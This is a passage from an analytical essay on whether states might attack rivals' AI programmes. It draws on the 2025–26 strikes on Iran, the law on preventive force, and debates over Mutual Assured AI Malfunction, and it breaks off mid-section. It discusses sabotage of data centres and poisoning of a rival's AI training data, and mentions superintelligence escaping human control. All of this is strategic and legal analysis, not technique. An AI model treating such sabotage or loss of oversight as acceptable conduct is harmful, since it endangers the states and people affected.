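Most of the uranium probably survived. In April 2026 Grossi said the largest part was likely in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images had shown a truck taking 18 containers into them just before the 2025 war. AP's *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026) reports his estimate that about 200 kilograms were there. Removing the material would take either an agreement or a major military operation.

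Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that they had not changed it by May 2026, after two months of the second war. American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets in that war, and the remaining nuclear material was probably too deep for their bombs.

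So the strikes added roughly six months to the time Iran would need. If next year's benefits count for 90 per cent of this year's, as in the earlier calculation, a six-month delay is worth about 5 per cent as much as permanent prevention. But this understates the effect of the attacks, because the six-month estimate assumes that Iran is going as fast as it can. More than a year has passed, and Iran does not appear to have tried. Fear of another strike and the killing of leading scientists may be two of the reasons. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, told Reuters that bombs cannot destroy knowledge but that killing people can destroy practical know-how.

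Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, made a stronger claim, telling the Senate in March 2026 that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Grossi agreed that they had set it back considerably but said that "a lot has survived", according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"* (2026). He was also sceptical of measuring the damage in months. These statements are easier to reconcile if Gabbard meant the enrichment plants and Grossi meant everything Iran would need to start again.

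The attacks made Iran's nuclear programme much harder to monitor. Before June 2025, inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). By November 2026 the only site they could still visit was the Bushehr power plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked that morning. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

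Western governments blame Iran for the halt in inspections and accused it of "stonewalling" at a meeting on 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's ambassador replied that his country would not accept being bombed and then hand over detailed information about its sites, the Iranian outlet Mehr News reported in *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors. But inspectors knew much more before the attacks, and a list of surviving sites would be useful to anyone planning another attack.

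It is also unclear whether Iran wants a bomb less than it did. Grossi has said he cannot rule out that some factions in Tehran now think they need one. *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that an American intelligence assessment in July 2026 found further strikes unlikely to soften Iran's position in negotiations. The war had also spread well beyond nuclear sites. According to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026), Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and by late August the war was depleting American weapons stocks.

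Current evidence suggests that the attacks wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants and probably delayed its nuclear program for longer than the official estimate. But most of the dangerous material is still in the country, out of sight, and the attacks have done serious harm that continues. This judgement could easily change, since scholars were still arguing about the effects of the Osirak raid thirty years after it.

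### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that a country was more likely to do either if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests were far apart.

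In a later chapter, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941. Most came during wars that had other causes. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished reactor at Bushehr during its war with Iran. Before 2025, the clearest cases of peacetime attacks were the two Israeli raids, one on Iraq and one on Syria.

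All the countries that suffered these attacks were autocracies. Fuhrmann thinks democratic institutions make a country's behaviour easier to predict, so a democracy with a nuclear bomb seems less frightening. Another possible explanation is that many democracies with nuclear ambitions had good relations with the strongest military powers. Some countries did consider attacking democracies, however. Egypt planned to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

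Costs stopped some of the plans. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other things. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor. He thought the mission would be easy but expected severe "blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. (Washington also considered force against North Korea in 1994, before a negotiated agreement.)

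Some of these factors fit the United States and China. The two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, their interests often conflict, and China is an autocracy. On this pattern, an American attack on China would be more likely than the reverse. But the statistics leave out targets that already have nuclear weapons, as both countries do. Fuhrmann mentions only one actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War in 1991 and missed. The United States in the early 1950s and the Soviet Union in 1969 considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime, but neither did.

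### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for an attack over AI, but they differ from AI in ways that could make an attack more or less likely.

Nuclear weapons programmes and AI programmes both need large buildings that satellites can photograph. Even so, American intelligence guessed the wrong material for China's first bomb, and the IAEA has lost track of an entire Iranian plant. Assessing a rival's progress is harder with AI, because photographs don't show what a data centre's computers are doing and no equivalent of the IAEA inspects them. An attacker would start with less information about its rival's AI programme than Israel had about Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

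Civilian use makes the decision to attack harder politically. Power reactors and enrichment plants can also serve peaceful purposes, and inspectors were at Osirak to check that the reactor there did. But a country can lose a research reactor without most people noticing. Losing a large commercial data centre would affect far more people, so the attacker would probably make more enemies. However, the attacker could also more easily claim that a commercial data centre had military uses, because many do.

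Whether an attack would work depends heavily on how dispersed the target is. Iraq and Syria each had one essential facility, so Israel could do great damage in a single raid. Iran had several, some under mountains. The largest AI training runs depend on a limited number of very large sites, but a government that lost one could take over computers from commercial customers or rent them abroad. Advanced chip production is more concentrated and harder to replace, but much of it is in Taiwan, so an attack there would hit a third party and possibly the attacker's own chip supply.

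Iran's uranium suggests a more basic difference, which is that an AI model can be copied. After the strikes, the most important question was where 440 kilograms of uranium had gone. Moving uranium takes trucks that a satellite may see, whereas the weights of a finished AI model fit on a few hard drives, and the owner can keep copies in many places. An attacker might hope to interrupt a model's training, but once training was complete, bombing the data centre would only limit how widely the owner could run the model, because copies elsewhere would survive.

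AI also moves much faster. China took almost ten years to get from Mao's decision in January 1955 to its first nuclear test. American officials had time to approach Moscow three times, commission a study and change their minds. If a national lead in AI is only a few months, a government that discovers it is behind may feel it has no time for any of this. A short delay also matters more in a faster race. Six months made little difference to the danger from Iran's uranium, but on many estimates it is about as long as the whole American lead over China in AI, so an attack that set a rival back by that much could change who reaches AGI first.

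Recovery time would depend on which country was attacked. Companies have built large data centres in a year or two, sometimes less, when they could get the chips. The United States has several times China's computing capacity and easier access to new chips, so it could probably absorb the loss of a few sites. China would find destroyed chips harder to replace while American export controls lasted. An American attack might therefore do more lasting damage than a Chinese one. But engineers in either country would still know how to build the models. Iraq's scientists had less to work from, yet their next programme was larger, secret and meant from the start to produce a weapon.

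## Whether law or ethics would permit an attack

A government that bombed a rival's data centres to stop it getting ahead in AI would break international law on almost any accepted reading. The law is less clear about sabotage that destroys nothing. Some lawyers would stretch the right of self-defence to cover an attack that is a state's last chance to save itself.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to maintain or restore peace, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

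Training a better AI model than a rival's is not an armed attack, however much it alarms a foreign government, so that government could not claim self-defence if it responded with force. Nor could China claim self-defence against American chip controls, because the UN Charter lists the interruption of trade among measures that do not involve armed force. But the Charter lists blockades among military operations, so China would have a much better case if American warships stopped chips from reaching its ports.

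States are also free to arm themselves, except where they have accepted limits by treaty or otherwise. The International Court of Justice found this in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the 1986 judgment usually called Nicaragua v. United States. Nicaragua had sued the United States for backing rebels against its government and mining its ports in the 1980s. The United States considered Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and saw it as proof of aggressive intent, a point the court dealt with briefly.

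Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on how capable its AI may become. If a state may lawfully build even an excessive arsenal, it may also lawfully build a superior AI model. A treaty could change that, but a breach would not by itself give the other side a right to use force.

### The Caroline and imminent attack

Article 51 mentions self-defence only if an attack occurs. Many governments and lawyers believe that an older right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter, and they trace it to the Caroline affair. In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara river, and an American steamer, the Caroline, supplied them. A force from Canada crossed to the American bank at night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died.

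In a note of 24 April 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming", and left no choice of means and no time to deliberate. The response also had to be proportionate. Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, quotes a historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements. The affair is an odd source for a rule about imminent attacks, because the British said the rebels were already firing across the river.

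A government that expects its rival to reach AGI in six months has time to deliberate, so it would fail Webster's test. It might pass if it had good evidence that the rival would launch a devastating cyberattack within days of finishing a system, but proof that the system was powerful would not be enough.

### Osirak, the 2002 doctrine and the High-level Panel

According to The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005), many people thought Israel was justified in striking first in 1967. But in *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council strongly condemned Israel's raid that year on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel not to repeat it and declared Iraq entitled to redress. All 15 members voted in favour, including the United States and China, according to the Council's voting record.

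The members also noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors were satisfied with its compliance. A state attacked over AI could not cite inspectors' findings in its defense, but it would not have broken a promise.

The American government took a wider view after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, noted that lawyers had usually looked for visible preparations, such as armies massing. Terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. The Bush administration therefore wanted to adapt the idea of an imminent threat, and claimed the right to act without knowing when or where an attack would come. *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (O'Hanlon and Rice, 2002) pointed out that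 this stretched preemption to include preventive war.

Even the Bush administration's doctrine of preemption fits China badly. It was aimed at rogue states, which the administration contrasted with the Soviet Union, a generally cautious adversary that deterrence had held in check. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its formal legal case relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, and the weapons it feared turned out not to exist.

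A United Nations High-level Panel replied to the American doctrine in 2004. It accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. The panel said a state that fears a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise force even against a latent danger. If the Council refuses, the panel argued, there will "by definition" be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. It rejected preventive attacks by single states because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

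This procedure would be of little use between Washington and Beijing, because each has a Security Council veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from a vote on using force. A Hoover Institution article argues more broadly that the panel ignored the incentives states respond to.

Governments may also stop caring whether their legal case persuades anyone. In June 2025 the United States still offered the Security Council a legal justification for its strikes on Iran, calling them collective self-defence alongside Israel. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critique of the 2026 war, argues that the administration no longer even pretends to comply with international law. If so, the law would restrain the United States mainly when allies refused to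 help with an attack they considered illegal.

### The last chance to act

The best argument for stretching imminence is that superintelligence could undermine the reason for the rule. A state must normally wait until an attack is close because by then force is clearly necessary and there is still time to use it. But if superintelligence let the leader disable a rival's forces without warning, the rival's last chance to defend itself might come months earlier, while the system was still in training. The panel's claim that a distant threat always leaves time would then be false, and a rival that had to wait until an attack was close would be unable to use its right of self-defence.

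Some governments already judge whether an attack is imminent by more than how soon it is expected. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence partly by how much harm an attack would do and whether there would be another opportunity to prevent it. The British government adopted his approach in 2017, mainly with terrorists in mind.

A few campaigners apply similar reasoning to AI. *Article XII*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence, cites Article 51 and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because the threat is so large and fast. The notes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treat narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Signing such a treaty might count as consent to its enforcement,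 though lawyers would dispute this. A country that did not sign would keep all its rights under the Charter.

An AI lead doesn't satisfy the usual version of the last-chance argument. The 2017 Tallinn Manual, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would let a state act at its last opportunity only if the attacker was clearly committed to an armed attack. A government that has not decided what to do with superintelligence has made no such commitment. In Fearon's model, the declining state goes to war because it fears worse terms in peacetime, and the UN Charter gives no right to fight for better terms.

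The wider objection is that the permission would apply to both sides. Suppose the United States could lawfully bomb Chinese data centres because China was close to AGI. Chinese leaders would then have reason to expect an American strike at any moment, and they could strike first under the ordinary rule on imminent attack. Both states would have a legal argument for attacking and a reason to hurry. This seems decisive against adopting the last-chance argument as a general rule, though it doesn't prove that no state could ever face a last chance to save itself.

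### When sabotage counts as force

Lawyers judge a cyber operation mainly by the nature and extent of its effects, as the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* explains. Malware that shut down a data centre's cooling and ruined its chips would probably count as a use of force, while quietly corrupting a model during training probably would not.

There is little state practice to show when a cyberattack counts as a use of force. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, write in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that many lawyers call it a use of force, but no government has formally said so. The National (2026) reported that a UN working group spent five years on the law of cyberspace and in July 2025 dropped a sentence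 that would have clarified when a cyber operation amounts to force.

Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to develop AI. They thought China's work was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not justify the poisoning as self-defence. But data poisoning would probably not amount to a use of force, in which case the United States would not need that justification.

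An attack would still have to respect the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another over matters each is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen judge an operation by its intended result. An operation meant to dictate China's policy could be illegal, while a carefully limited one might break no rule.

This permits less sabotage than it seems to. Sabotage intended to make a rival give up its pursuit of AGI is an attempt to dictate the rival's policy. If sabotage only slows the work without the victim ever noticing, it is easier to defend legally but cannot deter anyone. The same reasoning would also permit China to poison American training data.

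The victim's right to respond is just as uncertain. In Nicaragua v. United States, the judges treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so a state could suffer illegal force without gaining the right to strike back. The United States has long rejected this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. After a damaging act of sabotage, Washington might therefore believe that it could lawfully respond with missiles, while Beijing believed that such a response would be illegal.

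### Data centres as targets

Once fighting starts, a separate body of law governs what each side may hit, whether or not the war itself is legal. An attacker may strike an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

In March 2026 Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones and damaged a third in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Iran claimed that the Amazon sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, found no public evidence for this and called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but had too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, accepts that commercial data centres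 that support military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

The attacker must also avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage it expects. A bomb that destroys military files on a server also destroys any hospital records stored there. In 2021 an accidental fire at one data centre in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million web pages. Moffet and Travers conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. Many military lawyers, however, would treat the whole building as a target if armed forces made real use of it, subject to the limit on civilian harm.

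Moffet and Travers want governments to keep military computing in separate buildings. That would protect hospitals and banks, but it would also show an enemy which buildings to bomb.

A preventive attack is also harder to justify legally because the target's military value lies mostly in the future. A data centre training a general-purpose model in peacetime contributes to no military action. The word "purpose" covers intended use, so a contract to host military AI would help the attacker's case. But the benefit of stopping a rival from reaching AGI next year is probably too speculative to count as a concrete and direct advantage. American military lawyers take a broader view than most of what counts as a military target. They include industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, a category that might be stretched to cover AI companies.

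An attacker might also want to kill engineers. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that civilian staff are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities. It would be very hard to argue that someone training a commercial model in peacetime was doing so.

### Walzer and Luban on preventive war

An illegal attack could still be morally right. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer set out the traditional case for fighting to preserve a balance of power. Its premises are that the balance protects the freedom of states, so defending it is worth some losses, and that fighting early leads to smaller losses than fighting later.

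Walzer first replies that power is always shifting, so states that accepted this argument would fight constantly and often for nothing. He also thinks an attack must respond to something the adversary has deliberately done, and growing stronger is not enough. But he is less strict than Webster, and would let a state strike first if its rival clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thought Israel met these conditions in 1967.

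An AI lead could meet the third condition without meeting the other two. Beijing could quote Americans who hope AI will bring about an "eternal 1991", but Walzer does not count boastful talk as a threat in itself.

David Luban, an American legal philosopher, argued in his 2004 article *Preventive War* that a rule allowing every state to wage preventive war would make wars far too common. Leaders would apply the rule with poor information and in their own interest, and rivals could treat each other as legitimate targets. He allowed an exception for a likely victim of a rogue state, by which he meant a state with a militaristic government, a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing capacity to do harm. An attack by such a state might be so probable that the potential victim need not wait until it was imminent.

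Growing capacity is only one of Luban's four features. Americans and Chinese could each claim to see the other three in their rival, so the exception would be hard to limit. But the claim would be weak, because each country has lived for decades with the other's nuclear weapons without being attacked.

A critic of Luban can reply that a good general rule can still give the wrong answer in a particular case. If an attack really would prevent permanent subjugation, it seems perverse to refuse because other governments might abuse the precedent. Luban's defenders can answer that governments are bad at recognising such cases, citing the missile gap as an example.

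In another 2004 article, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane addressed this worry by proposing a way to hold governments accountable. A state that wanted to use preventive force would first have to make its case to an international body, and would face penalties if its evidence later proved wrong. The threat of penalties might restrain a middling power, but it is hard to imagine anyone penalising the United States or China.

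Neither Walzer nor Luban was writing about a danger that could arise without hostile intent, such as a superintelligence escaping human control. A government that attacked to prevent that would be more like someone stopping a reckless neighbour than a state defending its rank. But to claim this motive, it would also have to stop its own work on superintelligence, since otherwise its real objection would be to the rival having it first.

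Even then, the attack would need a reasonable chance of succeeding without making things worse. This is the last of five tests that the High-level Panel proposed for any use of force, after a serious threat, a proper purpose, last resort and proportionate means. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. An attack that risked nuclear war to delay a programme by a few months would fail this test, even if the attacker's fear were sincere.

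## Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. MAIM would deter countries from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, a threat that succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could still devastate the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

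### Why rivals would not stand by

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else as completely as the Spanish conquistadors dominated the Aztecs, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everybody.

Proponents of deterrence by sabotage expect the danger to grow fastest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in capability. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the leading country's allies would have cause for alarm, because people would be supervising very little of the work.

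A worried state could respond with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or, at the extreme, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. The state would begin with the mildest measures, giving its rival several chances to back down.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also makes the bolder claim that MAIM already describes the situation, whether or not any government has chosen it. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this by pointing to how exposed AI development is. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, most AI companies have lax security, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. Fixing all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on its models. *AI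 Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default.

The exposure is real, but that doesn't mean it is making anyone careful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prevent superintelligence altogether. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why, if the reasoning behind MAIM is right, we don't already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Perhaps leaders don't yet believe that superintelligence is close, in which case MAIM is a forecast. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks and colleagues don't clearly separate predicting this arrangement from recommending it. On the prediction alone, Delaney later estimated that sabotage or the threat of it has about a 25 per cent chance of holding the United States back.

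### The measures meant to keep it stable

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rivals who improvise could attack rashly, so they want governments to agree on ground rules. Each government would tell the others which AI projects it considered dangerous and how it would escalate if those projects went ahead. It would keep milder forms of sabotage available so that missiles were never the only option. Companies would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Rivals would also have to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, at first by spying and later through inspections, some of them aided by AI.

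Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race.

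Leaving AI companies open to sabotage is a lot to ask of any government, because a company that Chinese intelligence can sabotage can also be robbed, by Chinese intelligence or by a criminal gang. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepts that China could steal a rival's model and counts the theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. But the US government is cracking down even on distillation, which involves no break-in, so it seems very unlikely to leave its companies open to theft on purpose.

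### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead relies on deterrence by denial, in which a state threatens to make its rival's AI project fail before any attack occurs.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, and other targets only at the extreme |
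| When it acts | After a nuclear attack, or once one is on its way | Before the project succeeds, when it judges the project too dangerous |
| What it has to observe | Missiles in flight or explosions | Progress inside laboratories and data centres |
| Whether the target knows who struck | Almost certainly | Perhaps not, if the sabotage is covert |
| Whether the target can recover | Not for a very long time, if at all | Probably, within months or a few years |

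Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. The trigger is clear, the attack is visible, and the attacker's identity is known. The victim's weapons would survive a first strike, and enough of them would get through. The weapons don't launch themselves. Finally, both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and are unsure about the rest.

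Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. They say MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever carries it out. They are right that a different mechanism need not meet every condition of nuclear deterrence. But MIRI's checklist for deterrence in general, which isn't derived from the nuclear case, requires a trigger that the threatening state can monitor and a threat it can carry out.

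Anonymous sabotage also conflicts with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild attacks to warn the rival that it has gone too far, but an engineer who blames the damage on a software fault will not take it as a warning from Beijing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts part of the contrast into a formula. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike that would gain it V. With probability π the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. Otherwise the state suffers damage D, and it pays a fixed cost I either way. The strike is worth making only if

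V > (I + (1−π)D)/π

Let I be 1 and π be 0.1. The gain then has to exceed 910 if retaliation would do damage of 100, and 1,810 if it would do damage of 200, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

In the same model, a race to AGI has no equivalent of retaliation. A state that waits doesn't make a global disaster any less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway. A government that expects a terrible disaster therefore has no more reason to stop than one that expects a mild accident. MAIM is meant to restore a penalty, but that penalty is a damaged AI project, which a state would risk much more readily than a ruined country.

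### Seeing a rival's progress

A state that threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds must know how the project is going. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that either power could find out reliably. Arnold thinks spies would have to track new algorithms and model designs as well as chips and data centres. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised investors and, by their own account, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

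Arnold sees other obstacles too. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. At least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites, are working on advanced models. A state that wants to avoid sabotage has a reason to spread false information understating its programme's strength. An agent with enough access to judge a rival's progress could also steal its secrets.

Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts conclude that it is surging ahead, and the United States sabotages a harmless project. In another, the analysts miss a powerful new design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

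Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous with or without MAIM, because the race itself creates the danger. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. They hope inspections will gradually supplement spying.

This argument is a good defense of MAIM against the charge that it creates the problem, but it doesn't show that MAIM can work while the problem lasts. A threat to sabotage a secret project deters the project's managers only if they expect someone to find it.

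Inspections could help, but rivals would have to agree to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage as leverage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The plan is not entirely circular, since a government would know if a rival turned its inspectors away, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such a refusal as evidence of hostile intentions. But the government would then be threatening to attack a country for keeping inspectors out, and Washington or Beijing could reply, as Tehran does now, that inspections would help whoever attacks next.

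### Vague red lines

A red line is the point at which a state says it will act. It is obvious when missiles cross one, but harder to tell with AI, which improves a little at a time. Critics say the likely result is "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own. They write that disruption is clearly warranted at that point. They concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would mean too little to guide anyone, but they argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney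 adds that NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if allies never fired.

Vague threats evidently can deter, and critics who demand an exact threshold ask too much. But the threats in these examples are vague only about how bad an act must be to provoke a response. The victim of a blackout knows that something has happened, and radar operators can see the aircraft. Beijing might not know whether an American company had handed its research over to machines last month. MIRI also objects that waiting until a recursion is under way leaves very little margin for error. It would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would prevent some of the benefits of AI as well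 as the dangers.

The generals' warning is good evidence that vague threats work, but it is also an awkward example because it deters acts close to those a saboteur would have to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning, from the 2018 US nuclear policy review, to argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project by cyberattack.

### Sabotage that only delays

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue.

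A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let G be what a state would gain by winning the race, let s be the chance that sabotage stops it, and let K be everything it would lose by trying and failing, beyond what it would lose by halting. Going on is worthwhile if

(1−s)G > sK

If K, the loss from a failed bid, is zero, as in the RAND argument, a state can expect to gain by continuing unless sabotage is certain to work. If G, the gain from a successful bid, is 100 and sabotage works nine times in ten, K must be more than about 11 to deter the state. If sabotage works half the time, K must be more than 100.

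Nobody knows how often sabotage would work. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI admits that a few games are weak evidence. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

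Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences. Even if one did, they argue, the threats would still be useful. The state would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened the riskiest ones most severely. And if it carried on anyway, its rivals would learn what sort of opponent they faced.

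They make a fair case that sabotage could slow a rival, and in a close race even a short delay could matter. But slowing a rival is different from deterring it, and if both sides sabotage each other, they may still finish in the same order. To deter a determined state, its rivals would probably have to raise K by threatening targets outside AI. MIRI observes that this replaces deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which is usually more dangerous. MIRI also concedes a better argument for MAIM, that cautious leaders might avoid a huge investment with a high chance of failure even if it looked worthwhile on average.

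### A threat that could invite attack

Rehman and colleagues worry most that MAIM would make war more likely. Each side would study the other's AI programme with near-paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's account, if Americans believe that China will attack once the United States gets close to superintelligence, they may decide to attack first. The Chinese know this and have the same reason to hurry.

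Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these are problems with the race to superintelligence, not with MAIM. States will want to attack regardless of what anyone proposes, they say, and a known sequence of mild measures is safer than improvisation. They also think the option of limited sabotage makes war less likely, because a country such as Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt a rival's project nor steal its models.

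The safety-valve argument is a good one, and critics have not really answered it. The rest of the reply is weaker, because showing that MAIM isn't to blame for one cause of attacks doesn't show that it adds none of its own. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. A first strike was futile then because the victim could always retaliate. Under MAIM, governments are supposed to keep their AI projects vulnerable, so whoever attacks first may gain months while the other side rebuilds. This problem doesn't depend on the comparison with MAD, which Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss as unhelpful.

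They also compare MAIM mainly with an opaque, heavily protected race, which makes it look good. Mazarr would instead protect AI systems against attack, as would Frelinger and Mueller, who propose the "AGI Rideout" strategy. Mazarr would also add mutual promises not to attack.

### Whether the incentives settle

A further objection comes from game theory. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. MAIM would be stable if, in equilibrium, both countries held back and neither sabotaged the other. An invented example shows when that happens. A leader either holds back or races, and a follower either waits or sabotages. In each cell, the leader's gain or loss comes first.

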